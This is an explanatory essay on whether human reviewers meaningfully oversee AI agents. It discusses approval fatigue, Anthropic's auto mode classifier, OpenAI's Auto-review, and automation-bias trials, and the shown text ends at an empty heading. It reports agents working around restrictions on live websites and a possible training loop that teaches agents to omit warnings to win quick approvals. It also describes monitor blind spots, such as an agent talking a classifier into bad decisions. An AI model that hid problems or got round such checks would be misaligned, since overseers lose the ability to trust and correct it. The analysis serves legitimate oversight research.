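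One explanation for approval fatigue is the difference between fast, habitual thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. An overseer needs slow thinking to spot a harmful action, but repeated routine permission prompts encourage fast thinking, and people don't easily switch mid-task. Experienced programmers take similar shortcuts. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passed its tests.

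Loss of skill is a slower problem, and newcomers may never acquire the skill. A clinician who has only approved an agent's drafts may not learn to work up a case. Replacing tired reviewers with fresh ones won't help if the new ones don't know what a complete record looks like.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train or evaluate agents using signals such as user approval. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even harder to check. At the insurer, a reviewer might take longer to approve a draft that mentions an unreadable scanned page than one that leaves it out. If the developer counted quick approvals as successes, the agent could learn to omit such warnings. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from related findings, such as users' preference for models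 that flatter them, and have not measured the loop in deployed agents.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a tired overseer may not examine an explanation any more carefully than the action. Some of their evidence is indirect, including programmers' accounts of their own boredom and early brain measurements of people writing essays with AI. This evidence makes it plausible that the insurer's clinicians would have the same problem, but it doesn't show how quickly they would decline.

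They conclude that developers should give the overseer's needs the same priority as the agent's capability, and propose measures ranging from enforced breaks to planted errors. If they are right, a law that only adds a reviewer could fail even when the insurer obeys it, because the work would gradually make her less able to review.

### If reviewers catch few errors

If the insurer's clinicians miss most of the agent's mistakes, the argument that a person can notice missing facts largely fails, because it depends on reviewers improving decisions. It still applies to reviewers who get information the agent didn't have, for example by phoning the patient.

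The argument for a hearing can still hold, because the patient can point out the missing clinic herself. But if clinicians sided with the agent even then, patients would have no real hearing.

Someone also still needs to answer for the decision, but the responsibility shifts to the manager who set how many files each clinician had to review in a day, because the manager had more power over the outcome than the clinician did.

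Review would still restrain automation, since it costs the same whether or not the clinician finds anything. But using clinicians for this would be wasteful, and a legislature could get a similar effect by charging a fee for each refusal or a fine for each wrong one. So if reviewers do miss most errors, there is still a good case for giving patients someone to talk to before a refusal takes effect, but little reason to make a clinician approve the 800 requests a day that the agent would grant.

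## The case for replacing approvals with automated checks and preset limits

Companies that sell coding agents have largely stopped asking users to approve each action. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they think endless approvals wear people down. The companies respond by removing most of the approvals, while Mitchell and colleagues want to redesign the work so that the overseer stays alert.

In this approach, a person keeps authority over the agent but uses most of it before the work starts. She decides what the agent may touch, such as one folder of files but not the payroll system, and software enforces those limits. An action classifier checks the agent's riskier steps before they take effect. She hears about a step only if the classifier blocks it and the agent can't find another way to continue.

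### How auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as a safer alternative to switching off all permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read and search files freely because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project, since programmers keep earlier versions and can undo an edit. A classifier checks most other actions, including system commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere. Users can exempt specific commands, but auto mode suspends any exemption broad enough to let Claude run any code.

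The classifier is itself a language model and works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow an action and errs towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons through the case at greater length. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

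The classifier applies more than twenty default rules to block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security or interfering with shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. An engineer who types "cancel my job" has not authorised Claude to delete the job with the most similar name, which might belong to a colleague.

The classifier makes this judgment from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic feared that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also does not receive the results that the tools return, which at the insurer would include the patient's medical record.

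When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a screen and has no one to ask, it stops.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. That change probably brings auto mode to many people who have never programmed, but the safety data Anthropic published in August cover only Claude Code.

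### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can change certain files but by default can't reach the internet. It needs no approval for what it does there. It does need approval to act outside the sandbox, and Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits stay the same.

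*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with figures from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests.

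| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What runs without a check | Reading files and editing them within the project | Anything the sandbox allows |
| What the checking model receives | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | These, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
| When it stops trying | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
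| What happens then | The user approves actions by hand | Codex abandons its current turn |

Trębacz and colleagues argue for keeping the reviewer separate from the main agent. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish its task, so it may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. Engineers can also test and improve the reviewer's decisions using thousands of cases, which is harder to do with a user's attention. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted.

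A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of the action. The reviewing agent still checks the retry, and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy doesn't let users overrule the agent. In that case the software makes the final decision, which is the opposite of having a human in the loop.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It examines only actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so its value depends on where someone draws that boundary. If the insurer put its whole claims system inside the sandbox, the agent could change any patient's file without review.

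### Security specialists and routine approval

Some security specialists oppose routine approval because it is too slow. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, reports from RSAC, a large security conference, that Google Cloud's chief operating officer called a human in the loop "just too slow" for much of the defense against attacks by AI agents. A breach can now take thirty seconds, so waiting for approval can let an attack succeed. The insurer doesn't face this pressure, because a patient who waits days for an answer loses little if a clinician spends ten minutes of that time on her file.

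The volume of agent output to review is a more general problem. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep*, an interview with the security chief of a financial technology company, describes using separate models to audit an agent's output and pick out what a person should read. But according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), a report from another security conference, security leaders still wanted human oversight, as well as monitoring, audit trails and permissions limited to each agent's task.

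### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change by reporting that users approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% the company had reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but accepts that most of the commands were probably safe.

A high approval rate by itself is weak evidence that users have stopped reading the prompts. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and boredom can't explain that rate. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a user who reads every prompt with perfect care will approve 99% of them.

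The contrast with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to whatever appears on the screen. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than anyone. Anthropic also found in a study of Claude Code sessions that people mostly decide what to build and let the agent decide how. The 39% is good evidence that people think about plans, but not that they find the errors in them, because a user may also reject a plan when she has changed her mind or prefers another design.

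By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had already, at some point, switched approval prompts off or told it not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Because Python is a programming language, that rule permits almost anything.

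For these people, an action classifier adds a check where there was none. This is a strong practical argument for auto mode, because a safeguard that people can't tolerate may protect them less than a weaker one they leave on. The insurer's clinicians couldn't turn off their reviews, but they could approve drafts in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

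Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

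| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, and the tester alone stopped 13.6%. Adding the tester to the classifier therefore gains about half a percentage point, and it requires somebody to answer every prompt.

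The testers were also least useful where a second check was most needed. They refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Presumably some commands both look alarming to people and trigger the classifier, while others do neither. However, all these testers were also answering routine prompts, so the calculation doesn't apply to someone who sees only the few actions that a classifier flags as doubtful. That person might read each one more carefully.

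Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, though the drop may also occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Rest breaks and fewer prompts might restore the early rate, but even at that rate testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands.

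Anthropic was studying its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. It says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The experiment's bigger weakness is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A programmer who could lose a month's work has more reason to read what she approves. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

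Even if programmers working on their own projects caught such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 41% of them, less than half the share the classifier caught.

The classifier's 89% may also overstate how well it works in practice, because real dangers aren't always clear. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

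Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people doing their own work sometimes notice a problem. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

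Unlike the paid testers, these users had their own projects at stake, but they had also chosen which mode to use. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each step by hand when he works on live systems. If many users do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that can cause serious damage, so more serious damage would occur in them even if people and classifiers were equally good at preventing it.

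The percentages are also based only on flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then have involved serious harm. Without the flagging rate for each mode, the comparison can't rule out such similar totals.

Some of the harmful commands in manual sessions may never have reached a person either, because the user had exempted them with a broad rule. Although the 6.3% figure fairly describes manual approval as people practise it, it is a poor guide to what happens when someone reads the prompts. Anthropic could settle much of this by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other. For now, the experiment with paid testers is the better evidence, despite its artificial setting.

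### Watching instead of approving

Supporters of preset limits expect people to keep supervising, since experienced users tend to move from approving actions to interrupting them. Anthropic published figures on this shift among Claude Code users in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of Claude's turns that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes this as more nuanced than the idea that nobody reviews anything.

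The higher rate of interruption is encouraging, but experience may not be the only cause. Users who approve everything in advance have to interrupt the agent to correct it, while those who answer prompts can refuse one instead. The users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who found the agent useful enough to keep using it.

Interrupting requires someone to be watching. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished code changes in the morning. While he slept, only the preset limits and the classifier could have stopped a bad action. Limits don't always stop an agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on live websites, sometimes by working around restrictions, though the known cases had minimal real-world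 impact.

An agent can also do bad work while staying within every limit. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with an agent's help. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often divided up the task and checked the agent's output, and so finished less. The study is small, but it shows a failure that an action classifier isn't built to catch, since an invalid analysis doesn't delete or leak anything.

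### From dangerous commands to decisions about patients

Suppose the insurer replaces approvals of its agent's tool calls with automated review. If the proportions matched OpenAI's illustration, the 20,000 calls a day would lead to 1,440 automated reviews and about six questions for staff. The insurer would avoid almost all of the 28 hours of daily clicking, and patients would lose little protection, because five-second approvals provide little.

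But the refusal of the knee scan would probably not be among the six questions. The insurer told the agent to send decisions to patients, and the letter destroys no data and goes to the right address.

Auto mode's classifier could not detect the mistake, because it would receive the insurer's instructions and the outgoing letter without the medical record. The reviewing agent in Auto-review receives tool results, but these would show only four weeks of physiotherapy, because the first agent never found the scanned page with the other two weeks. The reviewing agent can look things up itself, but it rarely does. Both products' default rules are meant to protect systems and data, so a wrong refusal can comply with all of them.

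Both products let the insurer add its own rule. A rule that blocks every refusal or partial approval would be fairly reliable, because a model can easily tell whether a letter gives the patient less than her doctor requested. But it would leave 200 letters a day waiting for a clinician, so the classifier would enforce human review instead of replacing it. A rule that blocks only wrong refusals would need a model that can judge medical necessity. That model's error rate could be higher or lower than a clinician's, and the 89% from Anthropic's experiment doesn't indicate which.

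Even enthusiastic users of auto mode keep some approvals for actions that affect other people. The Nuro engineer approves Claude's reviews of his colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve emails or other messages to people. Vorwerck's examples come from marketing material, so they are hardly representative, but a vendor has little reason to invent exceptions to its own product. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

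The experiment's finding about people may carry over better than its finding about classifiers. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a trial in which 50 specialists analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points they had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they explained their choices afterwards, only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

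Approval fatigue doesn't easily explain this, because the specialists were making a few substantial choices in their own field. But following the agent was not a mistake, since both options were defensible and an expert without a strong view may reasonably take a suggestion. The trial suggests that a clinician's agreement with a borderline refusal would be weak evidence that she had reached the same view independently. It doesn't show that she would accept a refusal that the patient's record contradicts. A classifier wouldn't help in borderline cases either, because there would be no error to block.

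The insurer can't meet a duty of human review by adding software. If only a classifier checked the refusals, the decisions would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, and a Medicare Advantage plan would break the rule that a health professional must review them. OpenAI's Auto-review has a similar problem with the human-review rule in the company's own usage policy, because its reviewer is another agent. The clerk who approves each tool call is easier to replace, because none of these rules requires a person to do that.

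## The case against relying on the reviewer at all

The insurer's refusal could get past both a tired clinician and an action classifier, which raises the question of whether the insurer should use an agent for refusals at all. Some critics think human-review rules let institutions avoid that question. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, writes that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government, and calls the logic "politically reassuring". The critics think this reassurance is harmful because it makes unsafe automation look acceptable.

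### Two objections to human-review policies

Ben Green, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, has developed this argument in the most detail. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another fourteen stress that officials remain free to depart from a system's output, and seven require human input to be meaningful.

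Green first objects that people can't do the job these policies give them. He relies on experiments and field studies in which people given automated advice often failed to recognise when it was wrong. A stricter definition of review doesn't solve this, because giving an official the authority to overrule a system doesn't help her see when she should.

The second objection is that a rule requiring review makes a system look safe even if review doesn't work, so an agency can adopt software it has never shown to be accurate or fair. If the software then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result.

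A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court shows how a human reviewer can make a doubtful tool acceptable. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had considered a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis objected because the software's maker kept its method secret. Neither he nor the judge could fully examine it. The court allowed such scores, partly because the judge had discretion over the sentence, but required that they come with written warnings and not determine the outcome.

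Green illustrates the shifting of blame with a case from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. Detectives were supposed to treat a match only as a lead, and when the arrest became public, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The criticism was fair, since the detective had done little to check the match, but it drew attention away from the department's decision to use the software on poor-quality images.

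### Proof before deployment

Green would make the institution, rather than the individual reviewer, the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need empirical evidence that this form of oversight works. It would then submit both justifications for public review and could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Some uses would be prohibited no matter who reviewed the results.

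Green's proposal reverses the burden of proof by making the agency show beforehand that the review works. Under a human-review rule, a person harmed by a decision usually has to show that the review was a sham, as Uber's drivers did in Amsterdam.

The insurer could get such evidence by planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this mainly for noticing when a working reviewer's judgment is slipping, but it could also test reviewers before launch. Suppose the insurer runs a trial in which the agent's drafts have no effect on patients. It prepares 100 fictitious refusals, each contradicted by something in the record, and mixes ten a day into the drafts its clinicians review. If the clinicians catch 90 of the 100, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The insurer would also need to know how often its staff wrongly refuse care when they work without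 the agent.

### The moral crumple zone

The Detroit case fits a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already named in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argues that the person nearest to a failed automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down and started its backup pumps, as designed. But a valve that had opened to relieve pressure jammed open, and cooling water drained away. Other valves, left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup water, and no indicator in the control room showed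 that they were closed.

The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed to know. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that the system had too much water. So they shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident "except for human failures", though the commission also found systemic problems and recommended better control-room design. Elish adds that managers had kept the reactor running for weeks while the filters clogged, and had cut corners on valve tests to save money. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they took most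 of the blame for a situation that designers, managers and regulators had done more to create.

Human operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known cases, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technician's screen had indicated that the machine had delivered no dose. Investigators had also spent months establishing the cause before the press reported the overdoses.

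The insurer's clinician is easier to blame than that technician. The second clinic's letter was in the patient's record, so anyone can say afterwards that she should have opened it. Rules that give reviewers access to the full record help patients, but they also make it easier to blame a reviewer whose employer gave her no time to read the record.

Elish studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, but the law can follow the same pattern. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin's commentary for a Harvard law journal, describes what happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. She had reportedly been streaming a television show, so she bore some of the blame. But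 Uber's software had also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking while its own system was driving.

### When the customer supplies the reviewer

The company that makes an AI agent is often not the one that has to oversee it. Usage policies leave human review to the customer, so a vendor can rely on a safeguard it has neither designed nor tested. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote OpenAI's assurance to users of ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control". They reply that a pause button helps only if the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

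Passi and Singh studied scientists testing coding agents in a computational biology laboratory. Failures could look like successes, as when an agent reached a correct result by an invalid method or produced a plausible graph with its labels shifted by one frame. Passi and Singh argue that users should not be responsible for supervising systems "that were not designed to be overseen".

Blame can move from the vendor to the insurer and then to the clinician the insurer employs. The idea of a crumple zone fits the clinician much better than the insurer. The insurer chose the agent, profits from it and could hire more reviewers, whereas the clinician may control only how she spends her minute on each file. A small medical practice that accepts a vendor's standard terms is somewhere in between.

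Having two companies also makes Green's condition harder to meet. Only the insurer can test its clinicians on its own records and at its own pace, but the vendor controls the model and much of what the agent shows the clinicians. If the vendor replaces the model in March, the agent may make different mistakes, and a test from February may be weak evidence of whether clinicians will catch them.

Htin would therefore put part of the burden on the developer, who would have to prove that people can oversee the product. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management process. Passi and Singh propose that builders let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. The clinician could then click on "four weeks of physiotherapy" and see which documents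 the agent had counted. Passi and Singh also want customers, before adopting an agent, to insist on access to the records of any incident.

Green wrote mainly about governments but has since applied his doubts to private companies. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comments on Google, whose staff may have to review many Gmail account bans in little time. His requirement of democratic approval is harder to apply to companies, since nobody votes on an insurer's software. An insurance regulator could approve the agent before the insurer used it. A vendor could also ask for test results before letting customers automate refusals, though it would lose sales.

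### The cost of proof

Mitchell and colleagues, who would redesign the reviewer's job instead of giving up on it, warn that most deployers cannot afford to test an agent comprehensively. Testing the reviewers is cheaper. At ten minutes each, the 100 planted refusals would take about 17 hours of clinicians' time, half of what the insurer spends on review in a day. Inventing realistic errors would probably cost more than reviewing them, and the insurer would have to repeat the test whenever the agent changed substantially. To reach 100, a practice with ten cases a week would have to add ten fictitious ones every week for ten weeks, and its reviewer would soon notice. Planted errors also show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

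Delay can harm patients too. While the insurer gathers its evidence, its staff go on deciding cases without the agent, and they also overlook scanned letters. If the agent with mediocre review would make fewer mistakes than they do, some patients will lose care because the insurer waited. This is a good objection to demanding near-perfect oversight, but a weaker one to running a trial, because without a trial the insurer doesn't know whether the agent would reduce its mistakes.

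### Whether institutions would only produce paperwork

An institution can complete oversight paperwork as thoughtlessly as a reviewer can approve a decision. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer appears to have control but can't exercise independent judgment. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the conditions they need for meaningful review and whether their organisation protects them. The insurer could document these conditions and protections in a policy manual without finding out whether its clinicians catch any errors.

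Htin's proposal has a similar weakness. Following a widely recognised standard would count as initial evidence of reasonable care, so a developer with a complete file could defend itself even if the clinician could not see which pages the agent had failed to read.

Formal proof can create a crumple zone, as it does with aircraft autopilots. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency, even though people handle such sudden handovers badly. If the pilot then fails, the software has still worked as certified, so only the pilot can be at fault. A useful test therefore has to cover the person and the system together.

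The insurer could still manipulate a joint test by planting easy errors, or by giving its best clinicians ten minutes per case during the trial and one minute afterwards. An outside tester who chose the errors and returned unannounced would make this harder. This would cost more, but without it Green's proposal could make a bad system look trustworthy, which is the same objection he makes to human review.

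### Who answers if the reviewer goes

Defenders of human review worry that without a reviewer nobody would answer for a decision. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracies must assign responsibility to people who have both real discretion and a reason to fear punishment. People in a moral crumple zone have reason to fear punishment but lack real discretion. By that standard, too, responsibility belongs with the manager who set the one-minute target.

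In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person who sets an agent's purposes and limits should always have to answer for what it does. They argue that she must explain and justify her instructions even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. They distinguish this duty from blame, which requires a further argument.

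Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings that look unimportant and, over time, cuts a student off from supervision. Each refusal might have seemed reasonable to someone approving them one at a time. The leader has to explain why her instructions did not protect the student's access to her, and whether she checked the overall pattern often enough. Baum and colleagues still want the agent to hand some cases to a person as it works. But they warn against "oversight theatre" and argue that an institution should delay using a high-risk agent that it can't properly oversee.

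Explaining a bad refusal doesn't compensate the patient. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm whether or not it was careless. It would place responsibility entirely on the humans who configure the agent. Htin prefers a negligence standard, partly because strict liability could punish developers of open-source models for uses they never controlled. That concern hardly applies to the insurer, which decides how its own agent handles patients.

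European data protection law already keeps the company accountable when someone else clicks "approve". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 agent proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. It treats her approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and proposes correcting the agent's reasoning at the point where the mistake began. It notes that no court has yet divided responsibility between the company behind an agent and the agent's reviewer.

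So someone could still be answerable if the reviewer were removed. But the patient would lose the one person who might know her case, and neither a manager's explanation nor a successful trial would give her a chance to be heard.

### What this view would forbid

Defenders of human review would let the insurer's agent draft refusals if a clinician meaningfully reviewed each one. Supporters of preset limits would let an agent act alone where software could contain the damage and a person could step in. Green's approach would forbid some uses that both groups would allow under supervision. Before using the system, an institution would have to justify the use and show that any human oversight it relied on worked. For certain uses, no evidence would be enough.

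Some rules already prohibit a use outright rather than relying on human review. Anthropic bans using Claude for sentencing, and the EU AI Act prohibits certain forms of social scoring whether or not a person reviews the scores.

Htin gives the example of a hospital that buys a tool because it detects tumours doctors can't see. A doctor can't confirm such a finding by looking at the same scan, but her signature would still satisfy a rule that required only her approval. Under Green's approach, the hospital could not justify the tool with her signature. It would need other evidence, such as biopsies showing that the tool is usually right.

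The insurer might be able to automate its 800 daily approvals without a reviewer if it could justify using the agent for them on other grounds. The 200 refusals and partial approvals would have to wait for the trial. If clinicians caught only 30 of the 100 planted errors, the insurer would have to redesign the process or return the work to its staff, even if the clinicians were licensed, had the full record and spent ten minutes on each case.

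## Whether people who review machine recommendations catch the errors

Researchers have run trials much like the one the insurer would need, with radiologists, other doctors, recruiters and bankers as the reviewers. Wrong advice usually made these professionals less accurate, sometimes drastically, but the size of the effect depended on the kind of error and on the reviewer's experience. There is less evidence from systems in real use. In one case, doctors reportedly refused claims without opening a file, but in another, hotline workers used their own judgment when a computer's score was too low.

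### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

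| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the experiment can't show how they would have rated those 12 mammograms without one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

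In *Automation bias in action*, a newer study using a commercial product, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recruited ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases unaided, then read the same 60 cases six weeks later with the AI's marks on the images. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader flagged 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the AI.

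The set also contained 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these images, on which the AI's marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without the AI and two did so with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

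So these readers coped much better with a wrong mark, which they could inspect, than with a missing one. The agent also missed the scanned letter in the insurer's knee case, and nothing in its draft points to it. But the clinician has one advantage over the radiologists, because she can open the record and check the draft's claim that the patient had four weeks of physiotherapy.

Reviewers can miss more of an AI's errors and still do better overall with its help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them showing cancer, and were more accurate with AI support. If the AI is usually right, its help on most cases can outweigh the harm it does on a few. But higher average accuracy doesn't help a patient whose cancer both the AI and the radiologist missed.

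False alarms also sway some people more than others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated brain scans as normal in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated scans as normal equally often with or without the false alarm. The study had only nine readers, but the pattern matches the one Dratsch and colleagues found.

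### Doctors given faulty advice by a language model

The insurer's clinicians read text, so trials with language models are closer to their work. In an early trial of 50 doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnoses, although the model did well by itself. The trial used the model's ordinary answers and did not measure whether doctors notice bad ones.

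*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

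Doctors who received only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases. The figure was 76.1% for doctors who received faulty advice in three of their six cases. If this second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice.

That is a serious loss for doctors who had just been trained to expect errors. It also means the doctors usually reached the right diagnosis despite the faulty advice, though some may never have looked at it. They had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, more than the ten minutes the insurer's most careful reviewers get.

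### Recruiters and lenders who went their own way

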